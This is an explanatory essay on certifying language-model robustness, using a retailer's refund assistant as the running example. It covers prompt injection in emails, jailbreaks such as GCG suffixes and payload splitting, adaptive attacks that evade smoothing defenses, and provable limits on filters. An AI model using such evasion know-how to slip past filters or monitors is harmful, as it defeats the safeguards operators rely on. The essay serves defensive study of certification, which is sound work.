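# What a credible robustness certificate for a language model component could mean

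## What a robustness certificate for a language model would claim

In a robustness certificate, a responsible party states that a named version of a system has a stated property under stated conditions, including attack, and provides the evidence. Inspectors have long issued similar statements for boilers, aircraft parts and railway signals. Companies now build language models, which generate text one piece at a time, into larger systems that sort mail, answer customers and operate other programs, and some regulators and buyers want certificates for those too. The certificate would cover the language model component, which consists of the model and its settings, standing instructions and filters.

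A language model component is harder to certify than a boiler. Its output is partly random. Because it accepts any text, nobody can list all its possible inputs. Attackers can also study a particular defense and design an attack against it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

A retailer might use a language model as a refund assistant, which reads customers' emails, looks up the orders they mention and issues refunds. In this example, the retailer's written policy allows a refund, up to the amount the customer paid, if the parcel never arrived or the customer has sent the goods back. Businesses already use similar agents. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) reports attacks on five widely used models in customer-service roles. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and the most consistently successful technique was payload splitting, in which the attacker breaks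 a forbidden request into pieces that individually look harmless.

### One email, many answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The serving software then picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random choice. Lowering the temperature, T, concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and at zero the software picks that token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists other common rules, including top-k sampling, which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens.

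Suppose the refund assistant is at a point where the next token is either "decline" or "approve," with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 1. A customer who sends the same unjustified request a hundred times can expect about two refunds. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so "approve" comes up about once in 2,400 draws.

A language model defines a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses f(x) for this distribution and h(x) for the single answer that a fixed rule, such as always taking the most likely token, picks from it. Measuring only h tells a tester little about how often a product that samples from f will fail.

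Temperature zero does not remove all the variation either. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, attribute what remains to rounding. The order of operations affects the last digits of a rounded result, and that order depends on which other requests share the chip. In their repeated runs of four open models, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less, so borderline emails are the most exposed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, also found that some models' tokens varied at temperature zero. Engineers can make outputs repeatable, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

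Repeatable output can still be wrong, of course. An assistant that answers identically every time will also make the same mistaken refund every time.

### Chance, weakness and search

We write p(x) for the probability that the assistant fails on email x, over all the random draws that go into its answer. Failures can happen in three ways.

The first is chance, because p(x) is small but above zero on many emails, and failures become likely as the number of emails grows. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each of a set of risky prompts to a model 100 times and found failure rates of about 5.5 percent at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. An average of 5.5 percent could mean that every prompt fails about once in eighteen tries, or that one prompt in eighteen always fails, and a retailer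 would respond to the two cases quite differently.

If a component nearly always fails on one kind of email, it has a systematic weakness. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated roughly 100,000 variants of each of several school math problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The model repeatedly gave 12 instead of 24 as 2/7 of 84. Running a model several times and taking the majority answer is a common remedy for unreliable answers, but it reduces accidental failures while making systematic ones more frequent. With three independent runs, a majority vote lowers a failure probability p(x) of 0.1 to 2.8 percent but raises one of 0.9 to 97.2 percent. In Kim and colleagues' data, larger votes likewise filtered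 out the accidents and left the failures more concentrated on the troublesome inputs.

Attackers also look for emails with a high p(x). Their two main methods are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce something its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, which the model follows as if they came from its user. Any email the refund assistant receives could contain one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

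*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested whether searching for failures finds more of them than repeated sampling does. On two small models, a program that reworded math problems to induce errors found more failures in every setting than asking the original questions the same number of times. The errors mostly came back when the researchers reran each reworded problem five times. Attackers can also exploit chance. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98. A failure rate that looks tolerable for honest customers, who write once, therefore offers almost no protection against someone who can automate repeated tries.

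### Every email, or a random one

Two sentences that sound alike make very different promises. In one, the issuer promises that for *every* email the chance of failure is at most some number ε:

max over x of p(x) ≤ ε

In the other, the promise covers a *random* email from a stated distribution:

Σ_x P(x) · p(x) ≤ ε

Here P is the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs and conditions the system meets in use. The sum is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails the next time its function is needed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes both ideas from the older field of safety-critical software engineering.

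If one customer email in a million contains an odd phrase that always triggers a refund, that phrase adds one millionth to the average probability of a refund, and no ordinary test would find it. But the maximum probability across all emails is 1, and an attacker who discovers the phrase can get a refund every time.

Nobody can establish the stronger promise by testing every input, because a text of just 100 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary can take about 10^470 forms. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude that isolated failures are inevitable in so large a space and that practical certification has to be statistical. Their example claim has the weaker form, that the probability of a safe response to prompts from a given distribution is at least 0.99. They also define distributions of attacks. Under one of these, they found with 95 percent confidence that the small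 model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information. This finding is useful, but the distribution was fixed before the test. As Zhao points out, adaptive attackers choose their inputs in response to the defenses, so their success need not follow any such distribution.

Softmax gives each token a probability above zero, so a model that samples can in principle produce any answer to any email unless a rule such as top-k removes some tokens. Without such a rule, an issuer cannot promise that the model will never produce a particular answer, and can at most promise that it will do so rarely, whatever the email.

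The random-email promise is reliable only if its profile matches the emails the user actually handles. Zhao cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. With the same model, a user whose work is nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second would see about 87 percent success, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59 percent.

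Some researchers use "robust" for another property, stability, which means that small changes to the input hardly change the distribution of outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* rightly distinguishes stability from resistance to the worst attack, since an assistant that refunds everybody is perfectly stable but does not resist an attacker seeking an improper refund.

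### Whose failure, and of what

"Robust" also blurs three older terms. Zhao defines reliability as sustained performance of the required service under stated conditions, safety as freedom from intolerable harm, and security as protection against threats, including deliberate ones. A refund assistant that loses one valid claim in twenty is unreliable, though it does little harm. One that advises a customer to keep using a recalled heater is unsafe, even without an attacker. One that pays out because of a hidden instruction is insecure, even if it has served honest customers without error for a year.

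Security claims need different evidence from reliability and safety claims. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that analysts can study reliability and safety in benign conditions, where failures come from design flaws and bugs, but must analyze a malicious actor to study security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that developers who borrow established safety and security terms without the rigor behind them can give buyers a false sense of assurance.

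A certificate also needs to specify whether it covers the component or the system around it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells designers to treat language models as "inherently confusable" because, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains, a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. Databases can keep commands and data apart, so programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form. Because language models lack this separation, the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises putting more effort into ordinary, non-model software that limits what the system can do.

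For the retailer, that software might block any refund above the price paid and any second refund on the same order. A completely compromised assistant could then cost the retailer at most the price paid for each order. A claim about the system's maximum loss would hold even if the assistant failed every time. A system can also fail when its assistant is faultless, for example if it pays refunds twice whenever the network connection drops. Zhao therefore asks developers to derive a component's reliability target from the requirements on the whole system.

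### The blanks

An issuer who writes "this assistant is robust" has answered none of these questions. To answer them, the issuer must specify seven things.

The *property* states what counts as failure, and it is incomplete without a judge: the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as one. Judges err, and Chouldechova and colleagues show what the errors do. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate is on average

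(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent. The distortion grows when failures are rare. If one email in a thousand truly fails, and a judge catches every failure but also flags 1 percent of the good answers, the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate. A model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 and required ten "harmful" verdicts in a row, the measured success rate of one attack fell from 86 to 32 percent. Refunds are easier to check than most outputs, because a simple program can compare each one with the order records.

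The *inputs covered* include different phrasings of the same request as well as different requests. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The *attacker's knowledge and budget* are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can change, and what resources they have. Evidence here comes from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. It usually produces an attack success rate, which means little unless the tester states whether it is the share of attempts that succeed (1 percent in the earlier calculation) or the share of goals reached after many attempts (98 percent).

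The *failure probability* needs a unit, such as an email, a conversation or a whole attack campaign. The *statistical confidence* is a separate number that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the assistant's behavior. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a customer-support model is allowed to fail in at most 2.5 percent of conversations. Tests put the rate at 1.8 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is 2.9 percent, so the assessor does not accept the model, even though its true rate may well be within the limit.

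The *exact version* covers more than the model's name. Zhao includes the weights, standing instructions, sampling settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing, and asks assessors to record the judge's version separately. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) similarly requires any guarantee about a generative component to cover the randomness of sampling and specify the version or class of model it applies to. Finally, the certificate would state the *conditions that end validity*, since customers, policies and attacks all change after it is issued.

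A certificate for the refund assistant with every blank filled might read as follows. The figures are invented.

| Blank | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The assistant requests no refund that the retailer's written policy of March 1 forbids. Judge: a program that checks each request against order and delivery records, with two auditors for disputed cases. |
| Inputs covered | Ordinary use: emails in English, in the mix that customers sent from January to June. Attack: any email of up to 20,000 characters, including hidden text and attachments. |
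| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Knows the policy, the standing instructions and the filters. Cannot read the model's weights or alter order records. May send 1,000 emails in a one-week campaign. |
| Failure probability | Ordinary use: below 1 in 1,000 emails. Attack: below 1 in 20 campaigns, where a single forbidden refund makes the campaign a success. |
| Statistical confidence | 95 percent for each figure separately, from 3,000 randomly drawn emails and 60 independent campaigns, all without a failure. |
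| Exact version | Model file with a recorded checksum; standing instructions 14; temperature 0.2; filters 6; refund tool 3. |
| Conditions that end validity | Twelve months; any change to the version; a new refund policy; a new language or country; a marked shift in the mix of mail; a known attack that works on this version. |

This claim is about the component because it concerns the refunds the assistant requests, not those the retailer's other software lets through. Even if the first figure is correct, a retailer that receives 500,000 emails a year could pay almost 500 forbidden refunds. The second figure assumes that the coming year's attackers will be no more skilled than the 60 teams who tried, which no number of campaigns can establish.

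## Proofs that small changes to a prompt cannot cause failure

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but the kind is usually narrow. Most proofs about language models start with one text that the system handles correctly and show that the result stays the same if an attacker changes at most a certain number of tokens. The largest number for which the proof works is the text's certified radius.

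Most of these proofs concern a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a few categories, rather than a model that writes answers. The refund assistant might use one as a filter that reads each email first and holds back any that contain hidden instructions. If the filter catches a malicious email, the retailer wants to know that it would still catch the email after the attacker made small changes to the wording.

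### Averaging over altered copies

A small change to a neural network's input can abruptly change its output. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains that working out exactly when this happens is impractical for a large network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the single output with an average over many altered copies of the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the standard version for images in 2019. Their method makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Two nearly identical pictures produce nearly identical collections of noisy copies, so a label that wins by a clear margin for one picture also wins for the other, however erratic the network is.

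If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the copies receive the winning label, the certified radius is

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The radius is measured as the straight-line distance between two pictures, with each pixel value as a coordinate. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero.

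The formula assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the observed p. A change of size δ lowers that classifier's score to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), and the radius is the δ at which the score reaches the threshold, here one half (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*). Because the software can only estimate p from a sample of copies, it uses a cautious lower limit, usually from a Clopper-Pearson interval, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence such as 99.9 percent.

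Nobody can add 0.3 to a word, so smoothing for text has to alter the copies in another way. The simplest is to hide tokens at random. Let β be the probability that the software hides any given token, and let g(x) be the average score, which for the retailer's filter is the share of copies of email x that it flags. An attacker now replaces d of the tokens, turning x into x′. In some copies the software happens to hide all d of those positions. Such a copy of x′ is identical to the matching copy of x, so the filter gives it the same verdict. Because the software hides each position independently, this happens with probability β^d. In the remaining copies at least one of the attacker's tokens is visible. At worst, the filter flagged every one of those copies before the change and flags none of them afterward. Therefore

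g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d)

With a score of 0.99, a β of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is six tokens. Replacing six tokens can lower the score by at most 1 − 0.9^6, or about 0.469, which leaves it above 0.52. Replacing seven could lower it to about 0.468, which is below the threshold.

That is less useful than it sounds, because the filter must reach the right verdict 99 times in 100 while seeing only about a tenth of the text in each copy, or around six scattered tokens from a 60-token email. If the software hides only half the tokens, one replacement could lower the score from 0.99 to 0.49, and the radius is zero. Images are easier to certify because noise can mask an attacker's change to an image much more easily than it can mask a changed word. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the noise in a typical photograph is hundreds of times larger than the attacker's change.

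Chen and colleagues also give a method that works for any way of altering the copies. They consider the worst possible filter, which flags enough copies of the original to account for the observed score but chooses copies that seldom arise from the attacked text. Finding this filter is a form of the knapsack problem. For each possible copy z, the software divides the probability of z under the attacked text by its probability under the original. It then takes the copies with the lowest ratios until their total probability under the original reaches the observed score. The guaranteed score is the total probability of those copies under the attacked text.

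For hidden tokens, this procedure recovers the 1 − β^d bound. If the filter outputs only yes or no, items cannot be split during packing, and the bound improves somewhat. No tighter bound is possible from the observed score alone, because the real filter could be the worst case. Certifying a larger radius requires information about the network's internals.

### Erasing what the attacker added

Many attackers leave a harmful request intact and add a string of tokens that gets the model to comply. An automated method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for these strings using the model's gradients. The strings often look like gibberish.

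A simpler proof, which needs no averaging, covers attacks that add tokens to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check. The software runs a filter on the prompt and on every version with up to d tokens erased, and it rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original request. The software will therefore reject the prompt if the filter recognizes the original as harmful, whatever tokens the attacker added.

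The cost depends on where the additions can be. If the attacker can only append text, guarding against 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one continuous block anywhere in what becomes a 100-token prompt, guarding against three tokens takes 298 checks. If the three tokens may be scattered, the software must try every way of erasing none, one, two or three of them:

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

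The total for six scattered tokens is about 1.27 billion. Erasing six was feasible for Kumar and colleagues because their test prompts were short and their filter, DistilBERT, is a small, fast classifier. Even so, the average time per safe prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasing to 4.59 seconds for four tokens and 28 seconds for six.

Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If every shortened version of an honest email had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the filter, 166,751 checks would reject about 81 percent of honest emails. In practice the versions resemble one another, so the errors are far from independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts, and it still accepted 99.2 percent of the safe test prompts when the software erased up to six scattered tokens. They instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to act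 as a filter without training it for the job, and it did less well. It accepted 97 percent of safe prompts when the software erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Its performance deteriorated faster when the erased block could be anywhere, and there they tested only up to 12 tokens.

The share of harmful prompts that the procedure is guaranteed to catch is the share that the filter catches without any attack. For Llama 2 this was 92 percent of 520 harmful prompts, and for DistilBERT it was all of 120. Without the erasing, 12 tokens added by GCG were enough to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. These guarantees combine the two promises from the previous section, because they cover *every* addition of up to d tokens to a *random* harmful prompt from the researchers' collection. Catching all 120 prompts is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a filter that misses 2.5 percent of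 such prompts.

Erase-and-check does not cover attacks that replace words instead of adding them. Erasing the replacements leaves gaps in the original request, so the filter may not recognize it as harmful.

### An assumption about the attack

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies smoothing to the model's answers. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and collects an answer to every copy. It then checks whether the attack succeeded in each answer and returns one of the answers that match the majority result.

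Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's string is "k-unstable," meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the string's characters change. Given that assumption, the chance that most copies defeat the attack follows from ordinary probability. Chen and colleagues object that the assumption already implies robustness.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it does not hold. Success rates declined gradually as more characters changed. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 with randomly chosen characters, they fitted the curve

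success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On this curve, about 1.3 percent of attacks still succeed no matter how many characters change. The paper therefore adopts a weaker premise, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of its string have changed. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6.

The guarantee starts with a single copy, whose chance of defeating the attack is at least 1 − ε times the chance that at least k of the altered characters fall within the attacker's string. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and the software alters 24. At least six of the 24 fall within the string about 98 percent of the time, so each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.93. A vote among ten copies then defeats it with a probability well above their target of 95 percent.

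The arithmetic is correct, but ε was measured on attacks built without regard to SmoothLLM. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies. An attacker who knows about the defense can look for strings that still work after a few typing errors, as ordinary persuasive sentences generally do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in natural language, would need a higher k. An issuer who quotes the 95 percent should add that it applies to attacks like those in the sample. The masking bound needs no such qualification, because it holds however the attacker chose the tokens.

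### How large the proven radii are

Chen and colleagues studied robustness using both attacks and proofs, since a successful attack gives an upper bound on how robust a defense is and a proof gives a lower bound.

They found the upper limit by giving an attack program full access to the model and its defense, and letting it append 20 tokens to harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. They tried four defenses that involve no randomness: a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, and three methods that add protective wording to the prompt. On three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, no defense stopped the attack on more than 2 percent of the requests, and most stopped it on none. Earlier attacks did less well mainly because they divided the text into tokens inconsistently between the search and the final test.

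The same program did poorly against defenses that randomize the prompt, and between 62 and 88 percent of requests stayed safe. Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the defenses are robust. A person can append "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb-making instructions, and the detector will classify the result as safe. That suffix fits well within 20 tokens, but the program failed to find it because the randomness disrupted its search. A defense can therefore score well in an attack test just because the attacker searched poorly, which is the main reason to want a proof.

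For the lower limit, they certified detectors, which are language models instructed to label requests safe or unsafe. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 replaced tokens. For appended text, the average was 6.41 tokens. They attribute this second figure to GPT-4o as well in their abstract, but to the much smaller Llama-3-8B in their tables.

They reached these radii while altering 10 percent of the tokens for the first and 25 percent for the second. At those rates, the masking bound would certify nothing with a threshold of one half. Chen and colleagues instead set the threshold extremely low. At the 10 percent setting, the smoothed detector flags a request if more than about 1 copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. If the attacker replaces four tokens, the software hides all four in 1 copy in 10,000, which is still above the threshold. If the attacker replaces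 five, it hides all five in 1 copy in 100,000, which is below the threshold, so the radius can never exceed four.

A detector this sensitive would normally reject almost everything. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues instruct it to call a request safe unless the harm is explicit, and they report no false alarms on ordinary requests. But running it as certified requires tens of thousands of copies of each message to detect a rate of 1 in 22,000, which they acknowledge limits its practical use.

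A guarantee covering two tokens is close to the maximum possible for short requests, because changing even one word can make a harmful request harmless. Replacing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake," and a detector should classify the two differently. By counting the words that carry the meaning of each AdvBench request, Chen and colleagues estimate that no correct detector could have an average guarantee above 2.12 tokens. The proofs fall further short of the limit on longer requests. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the best proven average was 6.84.

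Work from 2026 has tried to enlarge the radius or measure it more finely. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace words in copies of the text with synonyms and discard copies whose meaning has drifted. With ChatGPT-3.5, they report average radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for the topics of news stories and 1.16 for school math problems. But a language model first strips each text down to its most important words, and the radius applies to changes in that stripped text. An attacker edits the full text, where changing one word could affect which others are kept, so the figures do not carry over to the message a customer sends.

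*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accounts for both the number of new tokens and how different they are from the originals. Models represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related words tend to have similar embeddings. The method keeps a random subset of tokens and adds bell-curve noise to their embeddings, so its guarantee can depend on whether a word is replaced by a near-synonym or an unrelated word. To cover appended text, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats the attacker's suffix as a replacement for them, up to a fixed length. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a repair step after the random changes, to preserve more of the model's usefulness, and analyzes smoothing defenses in general.

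The masking argument does not support the largest radius from this group. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrain Llama-3-8B to judge prompts with parts missing, which is a sensible response to the weakness of masking. They report an average radius of 14.6 tokens on jailbreak benchmarks while keeping 70 percent of each prompt. But keeping 70 percent hides a single replaced token in only 30 percent of copies, so by the masking argument the guaranteed score is at most 0.3.

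The discrepancy comes from their theorem. Let ρ be the share of copies that contain none of the attacker's tokens. As printed, the theorem requires the winning label to lead the other by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the last step of its proof gives 2(1 − ρ). For one replaced token that is 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1, so the proven radius at this setting is zero. Even the printed condition would allow at most seven replaced tokens with the 100,000 copies they sampled. They also report that the method cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. That result does not depend on the theorem, but an issuer should present it as a test result.

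### Attacks outside the radius

The retailer most wants to certify the assistant's answer. Chen and colleagues describe how smoothing can do this in principle. The score becomes the probability that a judge finds the answer acceptable, and the same bound applies. But the guaranteed score can never exceed β^d. To keep failures below 1 in 1,000 after a single replaced token, the software would have to hide at least 99.9 percent of the email, and the assistant could not answer it. Chen and colleagues therefore certify detectors, because they can set a detector's threshold as low as false alarms permit.

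A certified filter can be enough for attacks that it recognizes in their original form, because an email that the filter holds back never reaches the assistant. A malicious email that the filter misses even without tampering has no certified radius.

Paraphrase is a larger gap. An attacker who rewrites a whole email in different words changes nearly every token, far more than a radius of two, six or even fourteen covers. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover long, natural-sounding jailbreaks written by hand. In their tests, a defense with a proof for one kind of attack made Vicuna considerably weaker against one of these jailbreaks, which puts examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt. Vicuna resisted it 66 percent of the time without any defense, but only 16 percent of the time with smoothing that replaced random tokens and then used another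 model to repair the text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repair step reworded the requests in a way that made the harm less obvious.

Appended text creates the opposite problem, because a radius can be too large. Suppose a customer forwards a suspicious message and adds, "I received this today, please do not act on it." The addition changes what the email means, and a good filter should let it through. Erase-and-check deletes the addition, finds the malicious message and rejects the email. Chen and colleagues treat erase-and-check's infinite radius against suffixes in their comparison as a warning sign, and they advise choosing settings that let the detector respond to added words.

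A wrong prediction can also be certified as robust, because Wang and colleagues define a prediction as robust if it stays the same when an attacker changes a few words. The small model that kept getting two-sevenths of 84 wrong might well have a fairly large certified radius for its answer. Researchers usually deal with this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test examples for which the answer is both correct and provably stable. An issuer should do the same, because an average radius alone does not show how many of the stable answers are right.

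Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simple measures such as safety reminders may work better in practice than smoothing against real attackers, who usually lack full access to the model. But they claim that a proven lower limit stays valid when attacks improve, whereas a limit from testing can only fall. They also expect the proofs to improve as researchers use more facts about the network. Both points are reasonable, but the retailer's certificate covers any email of up to 20,000 characters, and a guarantee about two or six tokens covers a tiny part of that.

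### Pictures and training data

Customers may also send photographs of damaged goods, so a retailer could obtain one certificate for changes to the text and another for changes to the image. Delattre and colleagues prove that these two certificates do not, in general, guarantee the verdict when an attacker alters both text and image, even if each change stays within its certified radius. Words and a picture can also be harmful together when neither would be objectionable alone. The researchers' remedy is a single proof that covers both kinds of change at once, up to a set number of replaced tokens and a set amount of change to the image.

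An attacker might instead tamper with the assistant's training examples, which security researchers call data poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) prove limits on the damage in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of models choosing software tools into 500 separate groups, trained a copy of a small model on each group, and had the copies vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the copy trained on it. If all 500 copies agree, an attacker has to corrupt about half of them to change the outcome. For the median test case, the attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples.

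The vote chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, so here too a secure choice can be wrong. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single chip raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them side by side avoids the delay but requires paying for more hardware. The proof does not cover attacks through the prompt or the original model's training data, which all the copies share.

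### A bound for every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the probability that a model produces a particular forbidden answer. The limit holds for every prompt, of any length and wording, rather than only for prompts within a certain radius. This is the stronger of the two guarantees in the previous section, though each limit covers only one answer.

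Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model, L, reads the prompt x and proposes an answer y, which it does with probability L(y|x). A small guide model, G, has learned only from text on the intended subject and never receives the prompt. G(y) is the probability that the guide would write the same answer unprompted. The software releases the answer only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it asks L for another answer, up to T times in all, and then declines to respond.

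The proof is short. If an answer fails the test for some prompt, the software never releases it for that prompt, so its probability is zero. If the answer passes, the chance that L proposes it on any one try is L(y|x), which the test has just limited to 2^(kN) G(y). With T tries, the chance is at most T times as large. So for every prompt x,

probability of releasing y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker cannot change the limit, however much they change L through the prompt.

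The limit depends on the answer's length and on the probability the guide gives it. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the guide gives each token of off-topic text a probability of 0.01. If k = 2, the test multiplies this by 4 for each token. With a single try, the limit is then 0.04^20, or about 1 in 10^28, for a 20-token answer, but a much looser 0.0016 for a two-token answer. A stricter k tightens the limit but also rejects more legitimate answers. In their experiments, Emde and colleagues set k so that the test rejected 10 percent of on-topic text. They caution that a setting that separates on-topic from off-topic text well may still give loose limits.

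Each of those tiny limits applies to one exact answer, and a forbidden answer can be phrased in many ways. With the same k and a single try, the limits for all forbidden answers of 20 tokens add up to 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, times the total probability that the guide assigns to those answers. Unless that probability is below about one in a trillion, the sum exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues consider the sum impossible to compute in practice because nobody can list every forbidden answer, so they use the largest limit within a finite sample. For a medical assistant built on Llama-3-8B, for example, the sample was a set of questions and answers on non-medical subjects. The limit for each sampled answer is proven for every prompt, but extending the result from the sample to all forbidden answers is still an estimate.

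VALID could help keep the refund assistant from writing malware or giving tax advice, since a guide trained only on the retailer's correspondence would give such answers a very low probability. It could not prevent an improper refund, because the guide must give a substantial probability to "We have approved your refund", a sentence honest customers receive every day. Whether a refund is proper depends on the email and the order, and the guide has access to neither. If the guide were given the email, an attacker could manipulate the guide too, and the proof would no longer hold for every prompt.

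## Theorems about what no safeguard can guarantee

VALID's limit holds for every prompt, but only for one exact answer at a time. A retailer would prefer a safeguard that blocks everything harmful and allows everything else. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no such safeguard can exist. A certifier needs to know whether these theorems also rule out a more limited promise, such as the refund certificate, which covers stated inputs and a stated attacker and allows for some failures.

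### Programs that no rulebook can clear

Most of these theorems go back to the halting problem. If a program stops, anyone can confirm it by running the program and waiting. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Suppose the refund assistant writes small programs to search the order records, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. A program must never delete a record. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) assumes that the programs can express any computation, with unlimited time and memory, and that every approval rests on evidence a machine can check in finite time.

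The proof takes an arbitrary program Q and constructs a new program that runs Q, then deletes a record if Q ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs forever, so a rulebook that approved every safe program and no unsafe one would approve it exactly when Q runs forever. Running Q would show that it stops, if it does, and the rulebook's approval would show that it never stops. Together they would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such rulebook exists. Pérez-Acle also gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and breaks the rule if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true.

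This rules out a universal guarantee, but a gatekeeper can approve many safe programs and no unsafe ones if it also rejects some safe ones. For example, the software that checks eBPF programs, which extend the core of an operating system, approves only those it can prove safe. The retailer could likewise approve only programs that look up one order number and return the record, since it can recognize these by their form.

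Every such rulebook fails to approve some safe program, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and deletes a record if it finds any. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one. The program then finds no evidence of approval and never deletes anything, so it is safe.

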